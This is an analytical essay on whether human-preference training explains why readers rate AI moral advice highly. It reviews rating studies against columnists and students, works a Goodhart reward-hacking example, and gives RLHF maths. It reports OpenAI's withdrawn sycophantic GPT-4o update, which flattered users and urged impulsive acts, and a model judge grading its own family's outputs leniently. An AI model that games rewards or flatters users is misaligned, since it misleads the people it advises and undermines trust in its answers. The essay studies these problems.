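# Human-feedback training as an explanation for highly rated AI moral advice

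## Human-feedback training and the claim about moral advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce moral advice that readers often rate as highly as advice from people, and sometimes higher. Developers train these models partly on human judgments about which of several answers is better. Some researchers attribute the high ratings to this training. On their view, the training explanation, a model trained to give answers people approve of will also give moral advice they approve of, whatever its values. How much we can conclude from a high rating depends on whether this explanation is right.

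In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 twenty letters from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They also gave it one sample of Appiah's prose to imitate. One letter came from a 44-year-old man, married for ten years, whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a doctor who works long hours, believes he is a consultant, and he asks whether he should reveal the truth. GPT-4 replied that the secret breached the trust a marriage needs and had kept the spouse from making an informed choice about how hard to work. The reply also expressed sympathy for the man's wish to be loved for himself, praised his move toward honesty and assured him of his partner's love.

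Readers then chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's without knowing who had written which. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that readers preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices in a pilot with laypeople, business students and a panel of academics and clergy, and in 53.7% in a larger follow-up with laypeople. The margins are narrow, but Appiah is a professional ethicist. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4 on people's preferences between answers.

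### How preference training works

OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4, but it was much more open about an earlier model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. The trust-fund letter is more recent than that work, but it can illustrate what each stage of training does.

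Developers begin training by adjusting the model, step by step, to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing. The resulting base model has learned from a good deal of moral philosophy and many advice columns, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the man's letter, it might produce a columnist's reply, a second letter, or a string of reader comments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a base version of the model Llama 3.1 that was prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name and then continued into unrelated scraps of web text.

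The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the developers train the base model to imitate them. For the trust-fund letter, a contractor would write the reply a good assistant should give. After SFT, the model responds to letters with replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and the following stage, and the examples covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

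The developers then collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (four to nine for InstructGPT), and a contractor ranks them. One draft might tell the man to disclose everything tonight. Another might recommend the same thing gently, and a third might side with his family, who have always advised him to keep quiet. The ranking doesn't record the contractor's reasons, so the data are the same whether she preferred the gentle draft for its judgment or for its tone. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

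Human ranking is slow, so the developers train a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers that contractors would probably prefer.

In the last stage, optimization, the language model writes new answers to thousands of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the SFT version. No person needs to read the answers, since the reward model has replaced the contractors.

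Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of the comparisons, the reward model and the optimization. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The term "preference training" covers both. Lambert describes it as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

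Preference training raises approval, at least in general use. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced part of that gain, and preference training added more. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The team cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers involved, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

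### Three claims in one explanation

People who offer the training explanation usually assert several things in one breath. It helps to give each its own name:

- The causal claim: preference training causes the high ratings.
- The gap claim: what preference training teaches is how to win approval, and approval can part from moral quality.
- The evidence claim: the ratings are therefore not independent evidence of the model's values.

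Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue for nearly all of this claim. They say that answers invoking human rights and universal principles earn high rewards, so training teaches models to use that vocabulary for moral dilemmas whether or not they have internalized the principles. They call the result "moral ventriloquism". Their main evidence comes from more than 600 answers by 13 models to classic dilemmas, which they sorted by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, where arguments appeal to abstract principles, compared with about 20% for people.

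We would expect that pattern if the causal claim were true, but also if a model had learned its moral language from philosophy books. When the team compared types of training, they found that training type had no significant independent effect on moral stage (p = 0.065). This is only weak evidence against the causal claim, because the comparison was between models with standard RLHF, models tuned for coding and models tuned for reasoning, with no category for models without preference training.

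The gap claim has firmer theoretical support. It is an instance of a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an invented example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% something spurious, which for moral advice might be a flattering tone.

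| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, C is rare, and A is better than B and scores higher. A developer who checked the reward against a sample of ordinary answers would therefore find that better answers tend to score higher. But optimization favours the highest-scoring answer, which is C, the worst of the three. If the model always gave C, average quality would fall from about 0.74 to 0.4.

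Real training need not go that far, and the penalty for drifting exists partly to prevent it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward goes with real quality early in training, and superficial features dominate the score only when optimization pushes the model into unfamiliar territory. The same procedure can therefore improve advice for a while and then make it worse. This makes the gap claim hard to deny as a possibility, but the training explanation requires that approval and quality actually differ in moral advice, and by enough to matter.

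So the causal claim could be true even if the rest is false. Suppose the contractors are good judges of advice, and when they compare draft replies to the trust-fund letter, they regularly prefer the one that considers how the secret has harmed the spouse. Training then makes the model more likely to consider such things, and its ratings go up because its advice has improved. In that case, preference training would have caused the higher ratings without creating a gap between the ratings and the quality of the advice.

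The evidence claim could fail in the same scenario. A developer who wanted a model to have good values might well reward considerate answers, and if that worked, the values would lead to high ratings. The evidence claim could also hold when the causal claim is false. If a base model could already imitate a much-loved advice columnist without any preference training, its ratings would reflect skill at imitation and would still be little evidence of what the model values.

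### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that the advice rates well because it is good, and that it is good because the model learned a great deal about ethics from text. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers the best recent support. Philosophers had written marking schemes for a set of moral dilemmas, listing the considerations a good analysis should cover. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes for the same cases, three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, and four much smaller models captured 81% to 86%. But in ordinary essay-style answers, the smaller models covered only 53% to 58%, compared with roughly 70% for the leading models.

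Knowledge of what matters morally thus seems to be widespread even in small, cheap models, and using it in an answer is a further skill. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it does not show which stage supplied the knowledge or the skill. The two explanations may even describe the same process. Lambert holds that later training, at least when it is light, mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. On that view, the model learned the ethics from its pretraining text, and preference training got it to show what it had learned.

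Another rival explanation is that people may rate the advice highly because it is fluent and well organized, even when its moral content is ordinary. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), takes this position in its title. Their paper, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had found that people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of students. In the study with Appiah's column, Meincke and colleagues tried to limit the effect of wording by having GPT-4 copy his style and length, but they concede that their participants judged the usefulness of the advice and its delivery together. The wording explanation overlaps with the training explanation. Lambert describes preference training as largely training in style, so if wording raises the ratings, preference training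 is a likely source of that wording.

Another possible explanation is that the human competition was weak. Aharoni and colleagues took their human texts from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who had explained in a few sentences why an act was or was not wrong. The team picked the best answers, but even the best answers from a class exercise are a low standard. Weak competition explains some results much better than others. It does little to explain the comparison with Appiah, though even he was writing for newspaper readers and not for a panel scoring usefulness.

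These explanations can all be true together. In GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund letter, the point about the spouse's informed choice could easily come from the thousands of discussions of marital honesty in its training text. The praise and the reassurance at the end look more like habits that raters have rewarded. It is more useful to ask how much of a rating each explanation accounts for than to ask which one is correct, and the answer may differ between studies.

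### What a rating could be evidence of

A high rating might be taken to show that raters like the advice, that the advice is good, or that the model has good values. Each conclusion requires stronger evidence than the one before.

A rating comes close to directly measuring whether advice pleases the rater, but it matters who the rater is. *The Ethicist* prints its letters anonymously, so Terwiesch and Meincke could not ask the man with the trust fund what he thought of the reply. Instead, they asked other people, who had no secret to confess and no marriage at risk, to imagine being him.

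High ratings show that the advice is good only if the raters can recognize good advice. On many topics, their judgments can be checked later, for example by running the code they rated. There is no such check for the trust-fund letter, and a reply that comforts the man at his spouse's expense could please most readers. A Goodhart effect would be harmful here because it would make pleasing advice less likely to be good.

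Having good values is further still from giving highly rated advice. A model's values here are what it tends to favour and do across situations, including when nobody is grading it. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing the moral abilities of AI, makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them right. "You can perform well but not understand," he told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Even moral competence is not enough for good values, since a person can understand exactly why it is wrong to deceive a spouse and keep doing it.

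Models show some signs of a similar split. Kasat and colleagues found that models' stated reasons mostly matched their chosen actions, but some models gave high-principled reasons while choosing actions that fitted a lower stage of reasoning. Advice to a stranger is an especially poor test of this. Recommending honesty to the man with the trust fund has no downside for a model and probably wins approval, so it is weak evidence of what the same model does when the honest answer would score worse.

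## Reading the studies in which AI moral advice was rated

Since 2023, researchers have set moral advice from language models against answers from undergraduates, survey participants, advice columnists and professional philosophers. The models usually come out level or ahead. But the studies differ a lot in what the raters read and what they had to judge, and some of those differences affect how much room a result leaves for the training explanation. Six questions help with reading any study of this kind:

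- Who gave the ratings, and did they have expertise in ethics or a stake in the advice?
- Who wrote the human answers, and how did the researchers pick them?
- What did the raters judge, and could they call a tie?
- Did they know, or could they guess, which answers came from a model?
- Did they read one finished answer or hold a conversation?
- Which model wrote the answers, with what prompt, and could it have seen the cases during training?

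### The human competition

An early study, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers to fifty readers' questions, drawn at random from ten columns including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. About 400 people each read one question with both answers. They judged GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the team repeated the survey with new participants and answers of matching length. GPT-4's answers were again rated higher on every measure, which means that length can't fully explain the preference for them.

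Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4 with weaker writers, undergraduates, but tried to select their best work. Two trained raters scored the students' explanations on several points, including whether they gave a moral reason and how far the rater agreed with them, and the team kept the highest-ranking one for each of ten scenarios. They took GPT-4's first answer every time, but capped its answers at 600 characters because its initial attempts ran much longer than the students'. The final passages averaged 405 characters for GPT-4 and 324 for the students, so GPT-4 still had a quarter more space to give reasons.

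Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and her colleagues (2025) tested AI against both kinds of opponent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In their first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model than GPT-4, and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second study, 900 people rated advice from the newer GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*. They rated GPT-4o higher on almost every measure, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

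A published column sets a high standard for comparison, but it may have been in the model's training data. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing twenty letters that the *Times* printed after GPT-4's release. They point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the columns in Dillion's study. If that data included Appiah's replies, GPT-4o's advice may have drawn partly on the same text it was compared with.

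Familiar cases can also make a model look better than it is. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on two sets of twelve cases. The first set came from published research, where the wording tends to point to the morally important features. Raters compared pairs of answers on five aspects of moral reasoning, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of them. On identifying the morally important features, the raters' choices implied that GPT-4o would beat the human answer about 58% of the time.

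For the second set, the researchers wrote new cases without morally loaded language and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would have beaten them about 41% of the time.

This result counts somewhat against the idea that a manner learned in training is enough to earn high ratings. The models were the same in both experiments and presumably wrote in much the same way, so the raters seem to have noticed a weakness in the answers' content. However, the test isn't clean, because the raters also changed from mostly North American to mostly British, and the team recruited new people to write the human answers.

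### What the raters judged

Unlike letters to *The Ethicist*, the scenarios in Aharoni and colleagues' study did not involve anyone asking for advice. Half described moral wrongs, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and half described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Zhu and Lazar cite the study as part of the evidence that training, including RLHF, was enough to solve a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning. Short explanations of why acts such as armed robbery are wrong are weak support for that claim.

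For each pair of passages, the raters answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous. They could also say they had no preference. For a given quality, a rater who picked GPT-4 in all ten pairs gave it a lead of 10, and an even split gave it a lead of zero. GPT-4's average lead was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality and 2.1 for agreement. It was smaller for trustworthiness (1.5), virtue (1.2), fairness (1.1) and being a better person (1.1). There was no significant difference in emotion, bias or compassion, and the average lead for compassion was almost exactly zero.

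The raters therefore gave GPT-4 more credit for its intellect than for its character. This counts against a simple version of the training explanation, in which people prefer models' answers because they are warm and reassuring, since raters preferred GPT-4's answers here without finding it more compassionate than the students. Howe and colleagues' participants did find GPT-4 more empathetic, but they were reading replies to people with personal problems, which leave more room for empathy than an explanation of a robbery does.

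Aharoni and colleagues call their overall effect large (r = 0.64). This statistic mainly reflects how consistently the raters leaned toward GPT-4, which can be high even when the lean is slight. The median lead across all ten qualities was 1.4 out of 10. If nobody had answered "no preference", a lead of that size would mean that raters chose GPT-4 about 57% of the time. Some raters did answer "no preference", so GPT-4's share of the remaining choices was probably somewhat higher.

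The form of the question also affects the result. In their pilot, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants to rate single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and asked others to choose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. GPT-4's advice was rated 0.11 points higher, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). The 57% preference for GPT-4 appeared only in the forced choices.

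These two results are compatible. Someone who would give both replies a six must still pick one when forced to choose, so forced choices can reveal a preference too slight to show in ratings. In the team's larger follow-up, participants who didn't know the source again narrowly preferred GPT-4's advice but rated the two sources about equally useful. A headline that people "prefer" AI advice could rest on a difference this small.

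Wording may also affect all of these judgments. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues more broadly that wording influenced Aharoni and colleagues' ratings.

### Whether the raters knew the source

In the conditions described so far, all of these comparisons hid the source of the advice from the raters. Labeling the source can change ratings even when the advice stays the same. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people model-written advice on everyday moral dilemmas and described the adviser as either a language model or a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their minds equally under either label.

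Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of the label on choices in their follow-up, which had 642 participants in three groups:

- The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters.
- The second group read both replies with the sources labelled, and chose GPT-4's reply 46.8% of the time.
- The third group read the same replies without labels, and chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

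The comparison between the second and third groups is more reliable because both answered the same question about the same texts. The label lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points, enough to move it from slightly ahead to slightly behind. The first group answered a different question, about whom they would like to hear from, so the jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect that difference.

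For four of the twenty letters, people chose GPT-4 less often after seeing its reply. These letters were less emotional than most, and included one about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

People can still guess who wrote a passage when the author isn't labeled. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, only seven of the 286 raters suspected a non-human author before the researchers revealed one, and most thought that undergraduates had written everything. Once they knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% identified it correctly more than half the time. Participants in Howe and colleagues' study did no better than chance, while those in Dillion's study often identified the AI.

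Raters tend to rate advice lower when they suspect a model wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed to be AI-generated, regardless of who had written them. Similarly, in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a comparison of psychological advice, about 94% of the clinicians preferred the advice they thought an expert had written. Imperfect blinding therefore probably makes the models' lead look smaller, and is unlikely to have created it.

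People can prefer an AI's advice and still want a human adviser. In Howe and colleagues' two surveys, 77% and 85% of participants said they would rather have a human answer a question of their own. They did not know that they had just mostly preferred the computer's answers.

### Lay raters and experts

The researchers recruited most of the raters online from the general public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected to this in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He argued that a crowd worker who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had reached after long thought, and that it would be "wrongheaded" to treat the average of such judgments as more reliable than Appiah's own.

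A defender of the training explanation can turn this objection into a prediction. Most of the contractors who rate responses for preference training aren't ethicists. If the training has taught the model to please non-experts without improving its advice, the model's lead should shrink or disappear when ethicists are the judges. If the advice is better, ethicists should like it at least as much as laypeople do.

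The forced choices in Meincke and colleagues' pilot at first seem to support that prediction. The intervals below are percentages converted from the reported odds.

| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Everyone | 57% | 50–64% |

Laypeople chose GPT-4 more often than the experts did, and only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. But only 11 experts made forced choices, out of 17 who responded and 18 who were invited (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics). The experts' interval runs from a clear preference for Appiah to a very strong one for GPT-4, and it contains the laypeople's entire interval. By the usual conventions, reliably detecting a true difference of four percentage points would take roughly 2,300 independent choices from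 each group. The experts gave 110 responses in total, some of which were ratings on the seven-point scale.

The order of the panels doesn't support the prediction either, since the business students were the least impressed by GPT-4 and the ethics experts were in the middle. These data neither establish nor rule out a gap between laypeople and experts.

Researchers have found clearer gaps between lay and professional ratings on other subjects. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which laypeople and professionals compared answers to questions about sleep. Laypeople rated ChatGPT as more helpful and more empathetic than sleep specialists. The professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. A similar pattern in ethics would support the training explanation, if everyone preferred the model's warmth but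 only laypeople found the substance of its advice convincing.

Expertise doesn't always produce such a gap. The psychologists and psychotherapists in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* preferred AI-written advice overall when the researchers compared the advice by who had actually written it, and they rated its scientific quality about the same as that of the experts' advice.

Kilov and colleagues included professional philosophers among the people who wrote the answers. Twelve philosophers each responded to three of the new cases, and the team selected the best response to each case, partly for its philosophical depth. The lay raters didn't score the philosophers significantly higher than ordinary people on any of the five aspects of moral reasoning.

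Perhaps the philosophers' answers were no better, since the cases were everyday problems between people and the researchers had also selected the best lay answers. Or perhaps the raters couldn't recognize better reasoning. If so, their approval was a poor guide to quality even before anyone trained a model on it. The raters' weak agreement gives some reason to take this second possibility seriously. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison. With about eight raters per comparison, random choices would have produced about 64%.

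### Conversations and newer models

In all of these studies of moral advice except the one by Landes and colleagues, bystander raters judged a single written answer to a problem that wasn't their own, and they never had to live with the advice. A single answer also leaves out much of what an adviser does, such as asking what the person has already tried or changing the advice when a new fact comes up. In a live-chat experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants instead rated the adviser they had chatted with. The researchers told them truthfully whether the adviser was human, but only 64% of those paired with a person believed they had chatted with one.

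The models are old as well. Howe's, Aharoni's and Meincke's teams all used GPT-4. Meincke's team used it again in a follow-up whose protocol the journal accepted only in September 2024. The six models in Kilov and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have changed their models and training since then, so we can't infer from a lead for GPT-4 how raters would judge a current model.

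Tests with set answers provide some evidence about newer models. BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026) describes a test on professional boundaries in which ChatGPT 5.2 scored 22 out of 22 in January 2026. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21, losing a mark for choosing an option that unfairly criticized a patient. Because the answers were fixed in advance, a charming style couldn't gain marks. But the test covers settled professional rules, and many letters to *The Ethicist* concern matters that no such rule decides.

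The raters also came from a narrow range of places. Aharoni's and Dillion's were American, and Kilov's were mostly North American in one experiment and British in the other. Dillion's team called for research on how people in other cultures perceive AI's moral reasoning.

### How large the advantage is

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. In every row, the raters read single answers and the researchers withheld the source.

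| Study | Raters | Human answers | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | About 400 laypeople in each of two surveys | Ten advice columns | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ahead on all five measures, even at equal length |
| Aharoni and colleagues | 286 US adults | Selected undergraduate explanations | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ahead on seven of ten qualities, level on three |
| Dillion and colleagues, first study | 501 US adults | Other participants | GPT-3.5-turbo | Model ahead by small margins |
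| Dillion and colleagues, second study | 900 people | *The Ethicist* | GPT-4o | GPT-4o ahead on most measures, level on nuance |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | Laypeople, MBA students and 17 experts | *The Ethicist* | GPT-4 | No significant difference in ratings; GPT-4 won 57% of choices |
| Meincke and colleagues, follow-up | 212 laypeople | *The Ethicist* | GPT-4 | GPT-4 won 53.7% of choices |
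| Kilov and colleagues, published cases | 590 people, mostly North American | Selected lay answers | Six models | Models level or ahead |
| Kilov and colleagues, new cases | 586 people, mostly British | Selected lay and philosophers' answers | Six models | Three models behind laypeople at finding what mattered |

Most of these leads are small when put on a common scale. Laypeople chose GPT-4 over Appiah 54% to 60% of the time, and Aharoni's and Kilov's results convert to similar figures for the OpenAI models that did well. Howe and colleagues found a much bigger lead. The test statistic from their second survey implies that about 73% of participants thought GPT-4's answer was better, even though it was no longer than the columnist's.

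GPT-4 won by a larger margin in Howe and colleagues' study, where it wrote in its default voice, than in Meincke and colleagues' study, where it copied Appiah's. Preference training is one likely source of the default voice, but that voice may not explain the larger margin, because the studies also used different columns and different raters. They also asked different questions. Howe and colleagues asked which answer was better, while Meincke and colleagues asked which was more useful.

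The models' advantage in perceived quality is therefore small to moderate, and it comes almost entirely from ratings by lay bystanders. None of these teams tested what causes it. They all compared people with finished models, which differ from a columnist in the text they learned from as well as in their later training. To isolate the effect of preference training, the teams would have needed to show raters answers from the same model before and after it.

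## How training on approval raises ratings

Developers can train a model on several kinds of approval. Contractors may compare draft answers, users may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or another model may rank answers by written principles. Contractors usually judge answers to other people's problems, while users judge answers to their own, often within seconds and before acting on any of the advice. A model used as a judge may misapply the principles or have unintended biases. The training explanation therefore predicts that a model will learn different habits depending on who or what judged its answers.

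### What is public about the rated models

Most of the rating studies used GPT-4, and the best public guide to its preference training is still Ouyang and colleagues' description of InstructGPT.

OpenAI has said more about how it trained GPT-4o, whose advice Dillion's team compared with Appiah's. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The post doesn't give their weights. User approval was only one of these signals, so if this training did raise the ratings of GPT-4o's advice, rewards for being correct or safe may have contributed.

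The name GPT-4o also refers to several differently trained models. OpenAI released five major updates to the ChatGPT version during its first year, focusing on personality and helpfulness. Readers of a rating study therefore need to know which version generated the advice.

The six models in Kilov and colleagues' study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since 2023, Anthropic has trained Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Some of the approval that shaped Claude's answers therefore probably came from another model.

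### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it agreed with or affirmed users when it should have corrected them. OpenAI said it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

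OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Its automated tests looked good too, but none of its pre-release checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later described the release as "the wrong call".

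This is strong evidence for the gap claim, since users approved of a model whose behaviour was worse by its developer's own standard. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report what happened when it removed only the thumbs-up signal. It is also unclear how new that signal was. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company described such clicks as part of how it teaches its models in general, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

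The incident also suggests that not all preference training teaches flattery. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, its primary reward signal had limited sycophancy in earlier versions. The withdrawn version was in general use for only a few days, so it probably didn't write the advice in any of the rating studies.

### Training signals in 2026

People still compare answers, but models now do some of the judging. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have and why. Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers that fit those values, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on the results.

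Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes later training aimed at the values in that constitution. It also states that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection" and other tasks. The card doesn't specify how much of the training came from people and how much from models.

Using a model instead of contractors to judge answers removes some human biases but can introduce new ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A judge with that bias could favour Claude's answers in training if it recognized Claude's writing without being told, though the test does not show that this happened.

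Developers can also shape a model's apparent values without any approval signal. In research from 2026, Anthropic trained a base model on documents written by other models, including fictional stories and descriptions of who Claude is, before training it on a small set of chat transcripts. A model could learn a considerate, principled manner by imitating these texts. High ratings for its advice would then be poor evidence that training on approval raises ratings, even though its developer had deliberately trained the manner.

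OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says it made the change because models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec is now organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

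*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. According to the same passage, the model should also consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully, without treating its guess as the user's decision. For the man with the trust fund, that could mean mentioning his spouse's working hours even if he had hoped only for reassurance.

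Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. If training achieved both aims, approval would influence the advice's recommendations less and its style more.

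What counts as style is open to dispute. OpenAI's deletions included passages about kindness and loving humanity, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Raters have the same difficulty, because they can't tell from one warm reply whether the warmth is just a way of writing or something the model would act on.

The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but a model can fall well short of it. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and said it was testing new training methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI released the sycophantic update even though the Spec in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy.

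### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Suppose contractors compare two replies to the man with the trust fund. Both replies tell him to confess, but one is gentle and the other is blunt, and 62% of the contractors prefer the gentle one. To train on this result, the developers have to convert it into rewards. They commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer *a* a reward r(a) and assumes that

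P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero means raters split evenly, and a larger gap means a more lopsided vote. Solving for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), so a 62% preference implies a gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the rewards that make the contractors' actual choices most probable.

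The optimization stage then seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the favoured one by exp(gap / β). If the gentle and blunt replies started out equally likely and β is 0.25, the gentle reply becomes exp(0.49 / 0.25), or about 7.1, times as likely as the blunt one, and the model gives it about 88% of the time.

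| β | How often the trained model gives the gentle reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

At β = 1, the model uses each style as often as the contractors preferred it. At lower values, it almost always uses the style that a modest majority preferred, and the 38% who preferred bluntness have little influence.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the gentle reply only 1% of the time, the same reward gap and β would raise that to about 7%. This kind of preference training works on answers the model can already produce, which fits Lambert's view that light training mostly draws out existing abilities.

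These formulas describe an ideal result that real training only approximates. DPO is based on the same two formulas.

New raters with the same tastes as the contractors would prefer the trained model's reply (at β = 0.25) to the starting model's in about 55% of comparisons. In half of the comparisons, both replies are of the same type, and the raters split evenly. In 44%, the trained model is gentle and the starting model blunt, so the trained model wins 62% of the time. In the other 6%, the roles are reversed, and it wins 38% of the time. Even if the trained model always gave the gentle reply, it would win only 56% of all comparisons.

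So a large change in a model's behavior can produce a small lead in forced choices. GPT-4's lead over Appiah in Meincke and colleagues' experiments, which did not use GPT-4o, was about this size. That doesn't show that preference training caused the lead, because the experiments compared GPT-4 with Appiah's columns, not with an earlier version of itself. Training also changes many features at once, and together they could affect ratings more than gentleness does alone.

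### When training increases agreement

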